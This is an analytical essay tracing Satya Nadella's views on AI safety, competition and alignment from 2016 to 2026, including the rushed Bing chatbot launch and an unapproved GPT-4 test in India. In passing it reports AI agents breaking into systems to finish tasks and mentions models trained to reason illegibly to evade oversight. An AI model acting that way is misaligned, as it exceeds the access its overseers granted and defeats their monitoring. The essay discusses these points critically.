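In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, made a more serious allegation. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the joint OpenAI and Microsoft deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. The New York Times published his account, and the NZ Herald republished the article.

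Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed the account in the same article. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the allegation little weight at the time, noting that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it.

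Later accounts have supported Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that an independent member of OpenAI's own board heard of it only from an employee after a meeting. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 reported something similar. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam is a regional outlet summarising the New Yorker's reporting, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft would be, but Shaw's denial now looks doubtful.

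In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had established the joint board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and had applied them to GPT-4. If the later accounts are right, Microsoft bypassed an existing review process when it ran the test. None of these accounts says that Nadella ordered the test or knew about it, but they are relevant to how closely Microsoft followed its own rules while he was pressing for speed.

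### The release and the 2016 principles

Microsoft was fairly transparent with users of the preview. They could follow links to Bing's sources, and when the chatbot misbehaved, Microsoft publicly explained the problem within about a week. The explanation covered long chats in general, which still left Bing some way short of the "intelligible machines" Nadella had asked for in 2016.

Microsoft was much less open about its chatbot tests in India. It did not at first disclose them or what it had learned from them. Semafor called such disclosure "the bare minimum" for following Microsoft's own transparency principle, though it also gave the opposing view that Microsoft had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics. If the tests did use GPT-4, users in India were trying an unreleased model without knowing it.

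The chat limits count in Microsoft's favour on algorithmic accountability, the power to undo unintended harm. Staff noticed the problem, found a likely cause and changed the product within ten days, while it still had a waiting list. Although they could prevent more conversations like Roose's, they could not undo what the chatbot had already written to him or to the user in India.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #16* that the India test had "permanent ramifications" because it put the idea of Sydney into training data. Developers train language models on web text, including writing about earlier chatbots, and Microsoft could not remove that text by changing a setting in Bing.

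In the same principle, Nadella had written that designers must prepare for "the expected and the unexpected". The release did worst on this point. By February 2023 Microsoft had seen users provoke Tay, received complaints from India and heard OpenAI's warning, so it had reason to expect that people would argue with the new chatbot and try to unsettle it. A limit on the length of chats took only a few days to introduce, so Microsoft could have launched with one and raised it as the results came in. Instead, it added the limit after the public had found the problem, and then raised it.

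### Four ways to read the change

Nadella clearly changed his mind about whether chatbots were ready. In 2016 he called for more coordination, told chatbot makers to take "baby steps" and wondered about launching the next bot on a restricted body of text. In 2023 he announced a race and launched a chatbot that drew on the open web. He had a good reason to change his mind, because by 2022 language models could do things he had thought were a long way off. It is harder to show that his values changed, because the 2016 essay already had a commercial side and he did not ask anyone in it to stop competing.

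He may instead have held both views throughout. He referred to the principles and announced the race in the same speech, and defended both in one interview with The Verge. Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune three days after the launch, argued that Microsoft owed its lead over Google partly to the failure of Tay. If that is right, the episode that made Nadella think harder about safety also helped Microsoft to move quickly later. But anyone can hold two such views until they have to choose between them, and in Montgomery's account of the reorganisation, Microsoft had to choose and chose speed. The company's actions therefore support this reading less than Nadella's statements do.

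A harsher view is that the principles were never binding. They came with no tests, and Nadella did not want to "keep a score card". Microsoft went ahead despite warnings from its own staff and OpenAI, dismissed the team that turned the principles into product design, and appears to have skipped a safety review in India. But Microsoft also had an office and a detailed internal standard for responsible AI, and it limited the first release to people on a waiting list. The chat limits are the best evidence against this view. Microsoft imposed them in the second week of a race, even though they made the new Bing less useful and less exciting. The principles, or at least the embarrassment of being seen to break them, influenced Microsoft once the harm was public. No comparable case has come to light of the principles delaying the product before launch.

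Another possible reading is that the principles governed how to design AI and left companies free to release it as fast as they liked. This would fit with the essay, in which Nadella did not discuss the speed of release, and would also explain why he saw no conflict in February 2023. But a company cannot fully separate design from speed, because preparing for the unexpected and asking people outside the industry what they want from a product both take time. A company with only a few months will do less of both. Nadella could hurry without violating his principles as written, but hurrying made Microsoft less likely to meet them.

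## What Nadella has said since, 2023 to 2026

On 2 October 2023, eight months after the new Bing launched, Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's hold on search. He was much gloomier than in February. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* that he told the court that in the morning "you brush your teeth, and you search on Google". He said habit was so strong that users had no real choice of search engine, and that only a change in the default settings would make a difference.

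He also argued that AI could make Google stronger. He said Google wanted to pay websites for the exclusive right to train its models on their material, and would reward them with higher placement in its search results. Competitors would then have less to train on, and more people would have reason to stay with Google. Nadella called this a "vicious cycle". The judge asked whether AI might instead weaken Google, and Nadella replied that Google's advantage would remain. He attributed his confidence in February to "exuberance" at the prospect of raising a 3% share of search to perhaps 3.5%, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

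By the estimate Microsoft gave investors at the launch, half a percentage point of the search advertising market was still worth about $1 billion a year. So the testimony conflicts more with Nadella's tone in February than with his strategy, which had needed only "a few more users". But he did change his view of AI, which in February he had expected to cost Google more than Microsoft. By the time he testified, he expected Google's position to survive it.

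The Information commented that "CEOs often speak from both sides of their mouth," depending on who is listening. It pointed out that the government's lawyers wanted a ruling that would in effect cancel Google's deal to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, giving Microsoft a chance to win the deal. The Decoder added that presenting Bing Chat as a revolution in search would have helped Google's defence.

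Nadella had an obvious interest in what he told the judge, but he also had eight months of results showing that Bing had hardly gained any share. In August 2024 the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

### Google's reply and the results

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has responded to the "dance" remark several times. In May 2023, on the podcast where Nadella had made it, Pichai told Nilay Patel that he respected Nadella and thought Nadella had said it partly so that Patel would ask him about it. A year later he told Bloomberg that one way to go wrong was to play to "someone else's dance music". At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he offered to compare Google's models with Microsoft's own "any day, any time", and noted that Microsoft was using somebody else's models.

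Pichai was describing a company that kept to its own plan, which is hard to reconcile with Google's release of Bard in March 2023 over the objections of two of its own reviewers. Nadella got the reaction he wanted, but Microsoft gained little from it in search. According to Statcounter, Google's worldwide share fell from around 93% at the launch to just under 90% at the end of 2024, while Bing's rose from slightly over 3% to about 4%.

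Google also recovered in AI models, and by June 2026 it was leading the field with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*. Microsoft had lost the early lead it gained from its alliance with OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026), and was hurrying to build its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Semafor that these models now matched what had been state of the art "just a few months ago". Copilot had about 15 million paying subscribers, which analysts considered low for a company of Microsoft's size.

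Microsoft still profited despite this defeat. The Miami Herald put its annual AI revenue at more than $37 billion, up 123% in a year and over three times what Bing brought in when Nadella announced the race.

### Davos, and doubts about AGI

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Nadella said companies had to think about a technology's benefits and its unintended consequences "simultaneously", instead of "waiting for the unintended consequences to show up" (Letzing, 2024, *Microsoft's CEO on AI and limiting 'unintended consequences'*). He doubted that the world would still put up with technology companies that had not thought through "safety, trust, equity".

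This is a stricter standard than the one in the 2016 essay. The essay's principle of algorithmic accountability was mostly about repairing harm after release, whereas at Davos he asked companies to deal with harm in advance. The new standard is also hard to reconcile with his February 2023 argument for developing AI in public instead of in a lab. In Letzing's account, he did not present the new standard as a lesson from Bing.

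At Davos, Nadella favoured regulation and saw a "broad consensus" about how to contain AI's risks. He and others suggested that companies examine their large foundation models internally and that governments regulate particular uses, such as a medical device. The week before, Microsoft had briefly become the world's most valuable company, largely because of AI. The proposal would have left Microsoft and OpenAI to check their own models, but Microsoft would still have faced some regulation because it also sells applications.

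He was more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In early 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not believe in AGI as a milestone and that the real benchmark was economic growth of 10%. Growth can at least be measured, but Microsoft also had a financial reason to play down AGI, because under its contract at the time it stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

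By January 2026, investors were asking whether AI was a bubble. At that year's Davos meeting, Nadella answered that companies had to turn the technology into a new way of producing things or they "really will be stuck", Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune.

### The June essay and "social permission"

Nadella first made his main argument of 2026 in June, to software developers at Microsoft's Build conference. In an interview there with the podcast Latent Space, he said a platform should create more value for the companies that build on it than for its owner. He worried that AI models would break this rule because they learn so efficiently. A model can learn what is new in a company's work from only a few samples, and the model's maker could then sell the same ability to the company's competitors.

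His remedy was for each company to keep its own tests of what good work looks like and the records its AI agents leave as they work. To check whether this had succeeded, he proposed that a company try to replace one AI model with another and keep improving its results. "If you can, then you're in control," he said. Without such control, he did not see how the industry could reach a "stable equilibrium".

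On 14 June he made the argument to a general audience in an essay on X, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He warned of a world in which every company cedes value "to a few models that eat everything they see". He wrote that politics would not tolerate a few models taking all the value, and that there was no "societal permission" for a future that hollowed out whole industries.

A week later he was blunter in The Wall Street Journal. He said "you can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone," warn that AI could be a weapon, and still expect all the power you want for data centres. He compared the likely backlash with the anger that followed globalisation, when whole communities lost out after being promised the opposite. The industry had to earn "social permission", and a better story would not be enough, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants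 he helped build*.

He did not name the firms he had in mind, though The Next Web took him to mean OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had partnerships with both and was OpenAI's biggest backer. It had also just released low-cost models for customers unhappy with their AI bills, and was considering hosting a version of DeepSeek, a very cheap Chinese model. Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) likewise connected the warning to his plans for cheaper models and more control for users.

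Nadella returned here to two of his 2016 themes. He had written then that the tech industry should not dictate the values of the future, and he now said that nobody could "hand the world's curiosity to a handful of companies" and call it progress. The other theme was human agency, and he told the Journal that people need to feel they have economic opportunity. But he applied both ideas more narrowly than before. In 2016 he was talking about the whole industry, including Microsoft, and wanted a broader range of people to take part in design. In 2026 he was mostly talking about other firms' models, and he wanted to put Microsoft's business customers in control.

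His test of control has the same gap, because it shows whether a company can leave its AI model but not whether it can leave Microsoft. In the Latent Space interview he described the emails, meetings and documents in Microsoft 365 as "perhaps the most important database in a company", which AI agents could now draw on. A customer might change models often and still find that database very difficult to move. He also said a platform owner's own products should not be "a limiter" on other people's success. A month later, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft was giving Copilot priority for scarce chips over customers of Azure, its cloud service.

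In the CNN interview, Nadella declined to call AI a bubble but said it would end badly unless AI raised GDP. He had told Dwarkesh Patel much the same, but Microsoft was now spending a reported $190 billion in a year on AI infrastructure and had far more to lose if the growth did not come.

### From software bugs to "a world of hurt"

Nadella said little about loss of control of AI in June. By September he could hardly avoid the subject, because AI agents had broken into systems to complete their tasks and several frontier labs had said they would slow down. On 15 September, the hosts of All-In, a business and technology podcast, asked him whether the industry really needed to slow down.

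Nadella's starting point, which he called common sense, was that AI must serve people and remain fully under their control. On pace, he thought it mattered most to spread the technology widely and keep many companies competing. He said an agent that hacks into a system has a defect, much like a bug that makes a database lose data, and the only choice is to stop at once and fix it. He wanted continuous monitoring that others could audit and testing by independent outsiders, according to Lin (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site ifeng.

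The comparison is useful because an engineer who finds such a bug stops shipping, even if a competitor might get ahead. It resembles his 2016 promise to retrain any system in which somebody found bias. But programmers can usually trace a database bug to particular lines of code and confirm that they have fixed it, while a developer who trains away a model's unwanted behavior may not know what caused it or whether it will reappear in another form. Nadella partly conceded this in the same interview, when he called AI an experimental science whose workings people do not fully understand.

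Later that month he said of the industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed," and added that ordinary people want to see AI's benefits. In *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, Endicott (2026) thought the remark applied to Microsoft's executives, who kept talking about science-fiction futures while Windows users wondered why their operating system needed a chatbot.

In an interview that Semafor published on 21 October, Nadella called the frontier labs "magical businesses" but said AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything". He thought its effects outside software development had so far been incremental. According to *The case for coming second (Semafor)* (Neely, 2026), he described Microsoft's task as building a sturdy dance floor, a return to his metaphor of 2023. Neely's case for this strategy is that if models keep matching one another,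 customers can swap them freely and the profits go to whoever has the customers, as Microsoft already does. Neely also warns that if one lab pulls far ahead, companies that depend on other people's models will have to negotiate from a weak position.

In 2023 Nadella wanted credit for making Google respond to Microsoft. By 2026 he was offering to host all the competitors. This is a friendlier position, but it also sounds as if Microsoft no longer expects to win the race it announced.

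He made his most significant admission that same month on the venture capital podcast 20VC, where he said he had been wrong to expect alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, to come with scale. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) mentions this. His old belief had made speed look safe, because a company that quickly built more capable models would also be helping to solve alignment. If alignment is a separate problem, capability can advance faster than alignment does, which is a reason to slow down that does not depend on anyone's motives.

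On 18 November he went further at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in New York. He said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt." He also said that governments should ban models whose reasoning people cannot read, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*. Many current models write out intermediate steps that people can inspect, but a developer could train a model to reason in a form nobody can follow. In 2016 Nadella had asked for "intelligible machines" as a design goal. He now wanted governments to require a version of it, and a ban would apply to Microsoft's models as well as its competitors'.

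Much of the DealBook conversation was about an Outlook outage the week before, caused by a bug that Nadella said had no direct link to AI. "Of course, we should have done the testing before," he told CNBC later that day. But he expected more outages because AI was finding software flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. Banks used to test a critical fix for a week. Now attackers exploit a flaw as soon as it appears, he said, so the fix has to go straight into use. Critics of the 2023 race had also argued that hurry left too little time for testing, though the pressure then came from a rival search engine rather than from attackers.

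Around the same time he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that general AI is coming and will change everything. According to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), he was referring to the economy and the politics that would follow. He had also judged AI by its effect on the economy when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel, so this was not simply a reversal, but he now expected much more of AI.

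### The two frontiers

On 6 December Nadella published another essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", on LinkedIn, where many of his readers are professional software buyers. The two frontiers are building intelligence and building with it.

On building intelligence, he wrote that people were debating how to pace AI because nobody understands well enough how to scale models while keeping them aligned and safe. He called this "the right debate to have" and thought the problem more pressing now that AI was reaching fields such as biology, cryptography and computer security. He also welcomed the White House's September AI accord and the coordination with its task force. Six companies made voluntary commitments under the accord, but Microsoft is not one of them. These remarks are the closest he has come since 2016 to repeating his call for coordination, this time on the pace of AI.

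Most of the essay is about building with AI. Nadella wrote that the question is how much a task is worth, "not how much intelligence we can bring to" it. He borrowed the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return, so a sensible buyer eventually stops looking. Suppose a company uses AI to sort emails, and each mistake costs it 10 cents. A stronger model that cuts mistakes from 5% to 3% saves a fifth of a cent per email, so it is worth using only if it adds less than that to the cost of sorting each one. If each mistake costs $1,000, the same improvement saves $20 per email. Nadella suggested using small, fast classifiers to decide when a task needs a large model.

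This is good advice about costs, and it could relieve some of the pressure to build larger models. But the calculation includes only the mistakes the company pays for. When a bank's cheaper model wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the bank may never notice it. The 2016 principles on bias and accountability were meant for people in that position, and a company that follows the essay's rule would have to add them back.

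### What he leaves out, and whose interests it serves

In his widely reported statements of 2026, Nadella hardly mentions bias. He does discuss privacy, but mostly as a company's right to its own data. He says little about how a long conversation with a chatbot can affect the user, the problem that Sydney made famous. He has also said little about whether the race he announced in 2023 made the safety problems he now worries about harder to solve.

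Nadella is more open about jobs at other companies than at Microsoft. In June he objected to talk of wiping out white-collar work, saying that work would be reorganised, not ended. By December Microsoft had offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, and Nadella was complaining that not every team had "got the memo" on AI. Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, described the small group behind one of Microsoft's AI products as his model for a workforce of 223,000. The buyouts are voluntary, but employees who see a team of 11 become the template could reasonably wonder what difference there will be, for them, between reorganising work and ending it.

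Sceptics point out that his opinions have often matched Microsoft's needs. He described Google as unbeatable when a court might open up its deal with Apple, and warned about a few dominant models once Microsoft no longer had the best one. The Next Web observed that Microsoft is itself among the world's largest concentrations of AI power. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found the December essay a strong argument that was also convenient for the company that sells Copilot. Welcoming the debate on pace also poses little risk to Microsoft, since he told DealBook that the company could trail the frontier with far less computing power, and a slower frontier would be easier to follow.

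Neely accepts that Nadella's scepticism about the labs matches his self-interest, "which does not make him wrong". His motive is a reason to check his arguments, and some of them have held up. Judge Mehta agreed with him about Google's monopoly after hearing Google's side as well. The worry that a few companies could capture most of the gains from AI is no weaker because Nadella raises it, though Microsoft's position is a good reason to doubt that its own platform is the solution. His change of mind on alignment is harder to explain as salesmanship, because a company that sells AI gains little by announcing that its chief executive had misjudged how safe it would be.
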